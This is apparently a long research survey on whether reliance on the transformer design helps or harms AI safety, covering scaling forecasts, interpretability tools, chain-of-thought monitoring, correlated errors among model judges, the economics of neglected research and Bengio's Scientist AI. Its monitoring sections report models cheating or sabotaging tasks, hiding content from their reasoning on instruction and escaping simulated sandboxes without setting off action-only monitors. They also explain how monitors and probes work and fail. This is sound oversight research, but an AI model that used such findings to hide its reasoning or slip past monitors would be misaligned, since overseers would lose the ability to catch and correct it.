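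Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much models improve without any fall in loss, based on 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point yearly rise of the best open models. Someone who had perfectly predicted each model's loss could therefore still have missed about half of the progress. The plausible range for that share is 35% to 75%, and closed models may differ.

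### How well forecasts have held

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. It originally expected this length to double every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reports that the leading models of 2025 reached the predicted lengths one to three months early. By November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means a tenfold increase over a year instead of a little over threefold.

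The acceleration in AI capabilities came partly from new training methods. Epoch AI checked four measures of capability and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time developers began to train reasoning models with much more reinforcement learning. The fourth, a machine-learning test in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers didn't have to replace the transformer to use these methods, so capability trends can change even when the architecture stays the same.

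Pre-training has also become less predictable from outside. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. At the old rate, the probability a model typically gives the correct next token would grow by about 2% a year, and at the new rate by about 17%.

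The scaling law may still be correct. It predicts a model's error from its size and data, not how much a company will spend or which training problems its researchers will solve. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once. The loss figures fit this account. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but had hardly better loss. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computing power instead of dates, which would help show whether OpenAI mainly spent more or found better methods.

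Some of the acceleration could also be a measurement artifact. OpenAI has changed how it splits text into tokens, its test sample is small, and recent models train on more code. The extra code is less of a worry because Ivanov's results for the open models were similar whether the test used code or ordinary web text. An unannounced change of architecture could also have contributed.

A common architecture makes models more predictable, but for safety this mainly helps the company that trains the model, because it knows its own budget and data and can extrapolate from its own small models. Regulators and outside researchers have had to extrapolate from trends over time, and their forecasts of the last two years have underestimated the pace of progress.

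### How researchers look inside a model

The other claimed benefit is that researchers can share tools. Each layer of a language model produces a vector for every token, and interpretability researchers try to work out what information these vectors contain. The individual numbers in a vector are hard to interpret because one number may respond to several unrelated things, such as legal language and the names of rivers.

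A sparse autoencoder separates these mixtures. It is a small network that researchers train on vectors from another model, and it turns each vector x into a much longer list of features:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU changes negative values to zero. The autoencoder then approximates x by adding up one fixed vector per feature, each multiplied by fᵢ. Training reduces the difference between x and this sum, plus a penalty for large feature values. The penalty makes the autoencoder use only a few active features for each vector. Researchers can then read the passages in which a feature is most active and guess what it represents.

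Attribution graphs trace how features in one layer affect features in later layers and the model's output. The version Anthropic's researchers published in 2025 holds the model's attention scores fixed while calculating these effects, so it can show which information moved between tokens but doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another.

Activation probes are simpler. Researchers collect vectors from examples they have labelled, such as true and false statements, and fit a formula that separates the two groups:

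score = w · x + b

If the score works on new examples, researchers can use it as a warning while the model is running. They can also use a method called steering, which subtracts the average vector for one behaviour from the average for its opposite, then adds the difference to the model's vectors while it writes.

All these methods require access to the model's internal vectors, which normally means access to its weights. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering can be applied to any model that passes vectors from layer to layer. Attribution graphs depend more on the architecture, because the method holds the model's attention scores fixed and some architectures have no attention.

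### Testing the tools on other architectures

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer and a state-space model learn similar features. They compared Pythia, a transformer with 160 million parameters, with Mamba, a state-space model with 130 million, both trained on the same dataset. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of both models and ran a million tokens of text through the two models. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens.

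A correlation of 1 would mean that two features always rise and fall together. To judge the result, the researchers made the same comparison between two Pythia models that differed only in the random choices made during training, and between two sets of autoencoders trained on one Pythia model.

| Comparison | Average correlation of best matches |
|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, new autoencoders | 0.81 |
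| Two Pythia models with different random starts | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the match by only 0.02 compared with retraining the same transformer. Most of the mismatch came from the autoencoders, which don't find exactly the same features twice. But the autoencoders were essential to the result, because when Wang and colleagues compared individual numbers in the models' vectors without them, they found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

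The table also shows that researchers can reuse little directly, even within one architecture. An autoencoder trained on one Pythia model doesn't simply fit another, so researchers have to train a new one for each model. They can still share the method and the software.

There are two reasons to discount the 0.74 somewhat. Mamba had twice as many layers, so there were twice as many features to choose a match from. The closest matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single word, digit or punctuation mark, while more complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A feature for something like deception would probably be complex. But complex features also matched less closely between the two Pythia models, so the difficulty isn't specific to Mamba.

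Wang and colleagues also looked at induction, in which a model finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it then will follow it again. Mamba's mechanism closely resembled the transformer's, except that Mamba often stored information about a word at the position of the next word. A researcher who knew only transformers could look in the wrong place and conclude that the information was missing.

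Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested tools closer to practical safety work. They trained models to answer truthfully when a prompt contained the name Alice and to give systematically wrong answers when it contained Bob. The task had eleven versions, including arithmetic, geography and science questions. The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested whether the probes could identify the correct answers to hard questions with Bob in the prompt, even though the model was giving false answers.

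The results compare a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with a similar transformer. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Probe, difference in averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Probe, linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Detector for unusual activity, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 |

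The probes worked slightly better on Mamba, while a detector for telling Bob prompts from Alice prompts worked slightly worse. Some of the tools' failures were common to both architectures, as were their successes. On two of the eleven tasks, modular addition and squaring, the probes did no better than guessing in either model.

Steering also worked, though less strongly. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, and hardly affected some behaviours in either. Paulo and colleagues got similar results with RWKV, a recurrent design. Some of their experiments needed only light changes to existing transformer code.

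These results are encouraging, but they come from models that are very small by current standards, and neither study shows that the tools would work on a frontier model with a new architecture. The tools don't work reliably on frontier transformers either. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability needs further breakthroughs before it becomes a practical way to oversee AI agents.

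Many diffusion models are transformers, so they should be fairly easy to study with the same methods. The main complication is that each pass over the answer produces new vectors. A probe trained on an early pass, when most of the text is still hidden, might not work on a late one.

### Why transformers reason in text

For now, the most practical way to oversee a reasoning model is to read its chain of thought, which doesn't require access to the model's weights. A developer gives the text to a second model, the monitor, with a description of what to look for. The monitor flags suspicious passages, and the developer's system can block the reasoning model's action or send it to a person for review.

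Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government, explain why the text is informative. Models that cheat on a task or sabotage it often write that they are going to do so. Writing out reasoning is sometimes just a tendency, but on hard enough tasks a transformer has to do it.

Within one pass, information only moves up through the network, from each layer to the next. Attention lets the model use what it computed for earlier tokens, but only from the layer below. To get a result from the top layer back to the bottom, the model has to write a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. A model with 100 layers can do roughly 100 steps of calculation in a row without writing anything. If a problem needs 1,000 steps in sequence, intermediate results have to pass through the text at least nine times.

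The architecture guarantees that some of the reasoning appears in the text, but not that people can understand it. In principle, a model could use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they learned from human writing and tend to use words as people do. Readable reasoning therefore depends on both the architecture and the training data.

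Chain-of-thought monitoring also protects only against harms that take a lot of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues expect these to include many of the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, since that takes planning. A harmful action that needs little thought may leave no trace, and even a long chain of thought can leave out the incriminating part.

### Four ways to lose it

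Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile and describe four developments that could end it.

- Developers may use so much reinforcement learning that models drift away from readable English. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing keeps the steps understandable.
- They may train the chain of thought directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive. The text could then look better while becoming a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer.
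- Training on the final answer may affect the chain of thought indirectly, because the same weights produce both.
- New architectures may let models reason in vectors without writing anything down.

Only the last of these involves a change of architecture. The other three could happen while every company keeps using ordinary transformers.

Even the last one doesn't require a company to abandon the transformer. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small transformer, to feed its final vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. With this method, called Coconut, the model solved 34% of school maths problems, compared with 43% when it reasoned in words. But on a test that required searching through chains of logical statements, it scored 97% with Coconut and 78% with words. The researchers could sometimes translate the vectors back into likely words, so the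 reasoning wasn't completely hidden. In another design, published by Jonas Geiping and colleagues in 2025, a transformer repeats the same block of layers many times before it writes each token.

State-space models, by contrast, may keep most of the benefit. Their hidden state moves from token to token within a layer and doesn't carry results from the top of the network back to the bottom. In 2024, William Merrill, who later led the Olmo Hybrid work, and two colleagues showed that common state-space models are about as limited as transformers on problems with many sequential steps, so they too would have to write out long reasoning. Some newer recurrent layers, including those in Olmo Hybrid, can do somewhat more in their hidden state.

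Text diffusion falls in between. Usually only the tokens chosen so far pass from one round to the next, so a long calculation should still leave a trace in the text. But the model might finalize its answer before it fills in the explanation, and a monitor with only the finished text couldn't detect this. A world model that plans with abstract states, like the ones AMI Labs is working on, produces no written reasoning.

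### Signs that models are becoming harder to monitor

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can follow an AI system's actions and check that it works as intended. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change, and warned that it could become much harder.

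By December, AISI had evidence from its own tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One test measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to ifeng Tech's report (2026). Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. A transformer's layers still limit how long a calculation it can do without writing, but models can now do much more before reaching that limit, so fewer dangerous tasks may force them to reveal any reasoning.

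AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It tested models only with such instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they do this in normal use.

In a further test, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can do, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it still refused to take part. The monitor also caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*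 (2026) describes the usual practice as having one frontier model review both the actions and the reasoning of another. If monitors that see only actions are getting worse at catching escapes, losing readable reasoning would be more serious, because developers would be left with a weaker check.

The makers of these models don't publish their architectures, so new designs could account for part of the change. As far as outsiders know, though, the industry has relied mainly on transformers throughout.

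### How much comes from the transformer

The table shows what each tool depends on and what would probably happen to it if a lab replaced attention with state-space layers.

| Tool | Access needed | Main requirement | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Results of smaller training runs | Error falls smoothly with size | New constants needed |
| Sparse autoencoders | Weights | Vectors in each layer | Should work after retraining |
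| Attribution graphs | Weights | A way to trace information between tokens | Partial redesign |
| Probes and steering | Weights | Vectors in each layer | Should work, with weaker steering |
| Reading the chain of thought | The reasoning text | Long reasoning has to pass through understandable words | Mostly unchanged |

Attribution graphs depend most on the transformer architecture, and probes depend on it least. Overseeing a model through its chain of thought depends on only words passing from one step of reasoning to the next. Most transformers and most state-space models work this way, but developers can remove the restriction from a transformer without changing its attention mechanism. A state-space model that writes out its reasoning would therefore probably be easier to oversee than a transformer trained to reason in vectors.

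Access to the weights often matters more than the architecture. Wang, Paulo and their colleagues could compare transformers with Mamba because the developers of both had published the weights. They couldn't have studied GPT-6 or Claude this way, even though researchers understand transformers much better than Mamba. A common architecture helps outsiders only indirectly, when they develop a method on an open model and a frontier lab then applies it to its own models.

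There is still a good argument for staying with a familiar design. Thousands of researchers have spent years learning where transformers store information and how they fail. Every new architecture would have small surprises that take time to find, such as Mamba storing a word's information one position late. Meanwhile, a lab could be selling a model that its safety team understood less well than the previous one. This risk comes from switching quickly, though, and it would be smaller if researchers had already studied the alternatives. They have little reason to do so while nearly all important models are transformers.

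Some in the industry already see the loss of readable reasoning as grounds for rejecting a design. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers weigh monitorability before they adopt a new architecture, and explain their decision publicly if they release a model whose reasoning people can't follow. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several frontier labs founded, says that developers might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. A lab would find it much harder to refuse a design that halved the cost of every answer than to give up a slight gain in capability.

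## How one design can produce shared failures

AI developers often use one model to check another, for instance to monitor its actions or grade its answers. The checking model adds much less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

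P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In the example, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055.

| Correlation | Both checks miss a fault | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

More accurate checks help too. If each check missed 5% of faults and the correlation stayed at 0.5, both would miss 2.6% of faults. A very accurate second model can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one whose errors overlap less with the first model's.

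### When several firms use the same algorithm

A monoculture is wide reliance on the same or very similar systems. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

In the basic model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluators or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking of candidates. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

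The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluators. But if both firms use it, the second to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas with a separate ranking it could often have hired its own first choice. Also, if the algorithm underrates a good candidate, both firms will underrate that candidate.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can leave both firms worse off under two conditions:

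- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than its second choice.
- The firm that hires second gets a better candidate on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then however accurate humans are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would do better if neither adopted it.

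One of their examples has three firms and four candidates, whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order, the algorithm is 2 times less likely to produce that ranking, and a human evaluator is 1.75 times less likely. All three firms choose the algorithm and hire people with an average quality of 0.551. With human evaluators, the average would have been 0.552.

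That is a loss of only 0.2%. In another example, with two firms and three candidates, the loss is about 4%. The loss disappears under another standard model of ranking errors, or if the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the losses in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sensible individual choices can make everyone's decisions worse, but did not prove that they usually do.

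They think the problem extends to anyone who relies on very similar evaluations, including people looking for promising entrepreneurs. Investors who all judge AI startups the same way could overlook the same good one.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) tested these ideas by having 20 language models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been poor candidates. But the firms hired the best people when they all used the newest models, whose greater accuracy made up for their more similar errors.

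### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Some of this overlap is harmless, because a well-written test includes wrong answers that would tempt anyone. More worryingly, the overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

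Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Their measure of similarity corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 means they agree completely. Goel and colleagues calculate agreement from the probabilities the models give to each possible answer, so two models count as more similar if they are also similarly confident.

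They then had nine models grade the written answers of up to 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The graders gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one version of Alibaba's Qwen marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models. The Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

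Newer models share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. They estimated that a group of n models is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
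|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three rival companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Asking all three was barely better than asking one. These better models share a larger part of their errors than the small models do, but by the formula for joint failures, two of them would both be wrong on about 5% of pairs, compared with 16% for two of the small models.

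Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the correlation. If 3% of the pairs had the wrong answer marked as better, and all three frontier models correctly disagreed, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling errors made little difference for their small models, but those models were wrong so often that a few bad labels hardly mattered.

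### Why their errors overlap

Shared training data is an obvious cause, since most developers use large parts of the same public internet. If a false claim is common online, models with very different designs can learn it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It suggests that shared data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures are reasons for this. These figures probably overstate the problem, because errors also correlate when an event surprises every forecaster. Even two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

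Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, which can pass on mistakes. Outsiders often can't tell when this has happened. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, so a customer would have gained almost nothing by using one to check the other. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

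Training on human preferences may contribute to shared failures, but the evidence is mixed. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small models on preferences, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

Shared suppliers create the most extreme overlap, because many products can run on one company's model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different companies can also depend on the same cloud provider, so one outage could stop several at once, whatever their architecture.

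Buying models from different companies does not eliminate shared failures. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, using activation probes to judge whether claims were true. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Qwen model's errors resembled a Gemma model's more than a smaller Qwen model's.

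Measuring how differently models write may be a better way to predict shared failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of answers from 38 models to measure how much structure they shared. Models with less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. When five models voted, groups chosen for having less in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

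### Would another architecture fail differently?

The cleanest test is to train different architectures on the same data. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) does this with a transformer and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. All the models had 130 to 169 million parameters and saw the same text in the same order. From very early in training, the log-probabilities they gave to words had a correlation of at least 0.93 across architectures.

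That suggests data matters more than architecture, but the test covered correct predictions as well as errors. Many words are easy to predict from their frequency and the preceding words, so models could agree on all of those and still make different mistakes on hard questions.

Goel and colleagues studied mistakes made by larger models. They compared a Mamba model and a transformer from the Falcon3 family with transformers of similar accuracy from Meta and Mistral. All had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives their similarity scores.

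| Models compared | Base models | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and the outside transformers | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Falcon3 transformer and the outside transformers | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than data and later training. Their results also support a more hopeful reading, that a different architecture can make models less similar. In every comparison, the Mamba model was less similar to the outside transformers than the Falcon3 transformer was, and after instruction training its similarity was less than half as high. However, this is only one Mamba family, and its training data may have differed from the Falcon3 transformer's.

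Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, tested Olmo Hybrid against a transformer trained on closely matched data. For words such as nouns and verbs, the hybrid gave the correct word about 4% more probability than the transformer did, but this advantage almost vanished when a passage repeated earlier text. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at tracking people and their roles, while the transformer was better at closing brackets.

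Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) found that only 0.02% of features differed between the two designs and attributes the similarity to their shared training data. But in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026), Mamba's final-layer vectors matched those of transformers only about 60% as well as the transformers' vectors matched one another, though far better than chance.

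A hybrid model would probably catch some mistakes that a transformer makes in tracking who did what, but it would be much less likely to catch a false claim that both had learned from the same websites. None of these experiments measured how often large models with different architectures give the same wrong answer after identical training, so the benefit of using a different architecture could be small or fairly large.

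### Finding and repairing a common flaw

More people might also notice a shared flaw, and once someone has found it, it is easier to track down elsewhere, as the cracks in EDF's reactors were. A company that runs its own AI model can then fix the flaw for every customer at once.

Suppose 1,000 companies use AI, and each one affected by a flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing it on any day. If they all use one design with one flaw, somebody notices after about 10 days on average, or 10,000 company-days of flawed use. Now suppose they use ten designs, each with 100 users and its own flaw. Each flaw takes about 100 days to find, for a total of 100,000 company-days. If harm builds up slowly and repairs are immediate, the single design causes about a tenth as much harm.

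The advantage disappears if the harm comes all at once. Some attacks carry over from one model to another, so an attacker who finds a common weakness may be able to use it against many systems before anyone repairs them. Repairs also take longer when models from several companies share the flaw, because each company has to change its own model, and a fix that works for one may need more training or testing at another.

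People also have to notice the flaw, which is harder when models share it because their answers don't disagree. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, and a person can detect it without knowing the right answer. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors this way. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so someone who didn't know the truth couldn't tell their answers from correct ones.

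## Whether neglected architectures would be safer

In several economic models, competing companies explore too few lines of research. If these models apply to AI, some useful designs are probably going untested. Whether those designs would be safer depends on how each of them works.

### Why companies explore too few directions

Until the 2000s, carmakers put almost all their research into petrol vehicles, although many people expected a large future market for alternatives. Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, uses this example to explain how markets can neglect a promising technology. An inventor who improves a product that people already buy can profit at once, but one who improves a product for the future has to wait for buyers, and by then somebody else may be selling a better version built on the invention. Patents stop rivals from copying an invention, but usually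 not from making a big enough improvement to it.

In his simplest model, a scientist divides their time between a technology in use now and one that might replace it in the next period. The replacement happens with probability p. With probability v, another researcher improves on the scientist's work before the next period, and the scientist earns nothing more from it. Measured in periods of sales, one successful invention is worth this much to the scientist:

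current technology: 1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)

future technology: p(1 − v)

If p and v are both 50%, the current technology is worth 1.25 to the scientist and the future one is worth 0.25. Society also gains when someone else builds on the invention. If each improvement doubles a technology's quality, the two technologies are worth 1.75 and 0.75 to society. The future technology is therefore worth 43% as much as the current one to society, but only 20% as much to the scientist.

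If the chance of success grows with the square root of the time spent, so that the first hours on a project are the most productive, time is best divided in proportion to the squares of these values. The scientist then spends 0.2² / (1 + 0.2²), or about 4%, of their time on the future technology, while society would want about 16%.

| Chance that someone else improves the invention | Time the scientist spends on the future technology | Time society would want |
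|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 11% |
| 50% | 4% | 16% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 19% |

The gap is widest where researchers quickly build on each other's work, as they do in AI. But the result also depends on the future technology having a fairly high chance of taking over. If that chance were 5% instead of 50%, with v still at 50%, even the socially optimal share of the scientist's time to spend on it would be only about 0.1%. Someone confident that transformers will stay dominant can therefore accept the model and still see little reason to fund alternatives.

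Acemoglu adds that researchers with unusual beliefs or motives can partly correct the problem, because they work on neglected technologies even when it doesn't pay. Prominent examples in AI include Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

Companies may also crowd into the most valuable problems, even when inventors receive the full value of what they invent. Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) gives an example with two researchers, two rounds of work and two problems, worth 3 and 1. In each round, one researcher has a 37.5% chance of solving a problem, and two working on the same problem have a 50% chance. They produce 2.50 on average if both start on the valuable problem, and 2.55 if they split up. But if one starts on the valuable problem, the other can expect 1.25 from joining and 0.90 from starting on the neglected one, so both choose the valuable problem. The loss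 is only 2% in this example, but it reaches about 20% in one of the paper's calculations with many problems.

In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) find that companies race towards easy projects that are less valuable, and also favour difficult ones if they can keep more of the value for themselves. The second bias matters for safety because a lab can charge customers for a model that writes better code, but can't charge the public for the disasters it prevents.

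Correcting the bias is difficult because a good policy has to account for inventions that nobody has made. Patents and prizes reward only the inventions that companies do make, and according to another version of the abstract, on Marginal Revolution (2017), they may leave society worse off than no policy at all. A government that wants to subsidise safer architectures would likewise have to judge designs that don't exist yet.

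### Scientist AI

The most detailed safety case for an alternative design comes from Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger is agency, meaning that a system plans and acts to achieve goals. Language models can pick up human goals such as self-preservation by imitating human writing, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for getting results. The paper proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without trying to change them.

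*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which software first rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. If a website says that a drug cures colds, the data records only that the website said so, along with details such as the date. Direct measurements, completed computations and proofs go in as facts. During training, the system has to consider that the website may have said so because the drug really does cure colds.

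An ordinary language model learns what people are likely to write next. Scientist AI's predictor, Q, learns how likely a statement y is to be true, given a context x and the dataset D:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

For harder questions, a second component generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. The predictor is a neural network and could well be a transformer, so Scientist AI would differ from today's paradigm mainly in its data and training.

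The most important rule is that training must never reward the predictor for what its answers cause. Developers may record those effects and use them as data for a later model. But they may not choose one version of the predictor over another because it had better effects, even if the effect they wanted was safety.

A company could also use the predictor as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acts, software uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the action. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and blocks the action if the difference reaches a threshold. If the estimates are 0.1% with the action and 0.01% without it, the difference is about 2.3. A threshold of 1 would block the action even though the harm is unlikely.

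### How strong the argument for Scientist AI is

A predictor could still turn out dangerous by accident. Bengio and his co-authors reply that, to cause a catastrophe, it would have to underestimate the danger many times in a coordinated way. They expect such patterns to be very rare among randomly initialised networks, and training gives no direct reward for them. They prove this limit:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

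Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with similar training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short once C and R are defined, but nobody can calculate either number in practice. To suggest how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that has to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

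They note that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example may still understate the danger, because a single hidden goal could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million had such a goal, R would be at least about one in a million, however many errors the harm required.

The predictor's answers may also not reflect what it has worked out internally. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021, and Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved it. Their design makes the system write its intermediate reasoning in statements people can read, but some of what the network has learned may be impossible to put into words.

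The best-known practical objection to Scientist AI comes from a 2016 essay that predates it, in which the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that only give advice will lose to systems that act, because agents are more useful and can choose what to learn next. Companies could keep their agents and use the predictor as a guardrail, which partly answers this objection. But a user could turn an honest predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking it. The safety theorem doesn't cover agents built this way, or people who misuse honest predictions.

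So far, the case for Scientist AI rests on theory. The 2026 paper lists what the data-rewriting software must do but doesn't provide a finished algorithm, and it leaves much of the experimental testing for later. It does suggest a test that could prove the argument wrong, in which researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. If they found many, that would show that R is too large. A search that found none would prove little, because it might have missed them.

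### Guaranteed safe AI

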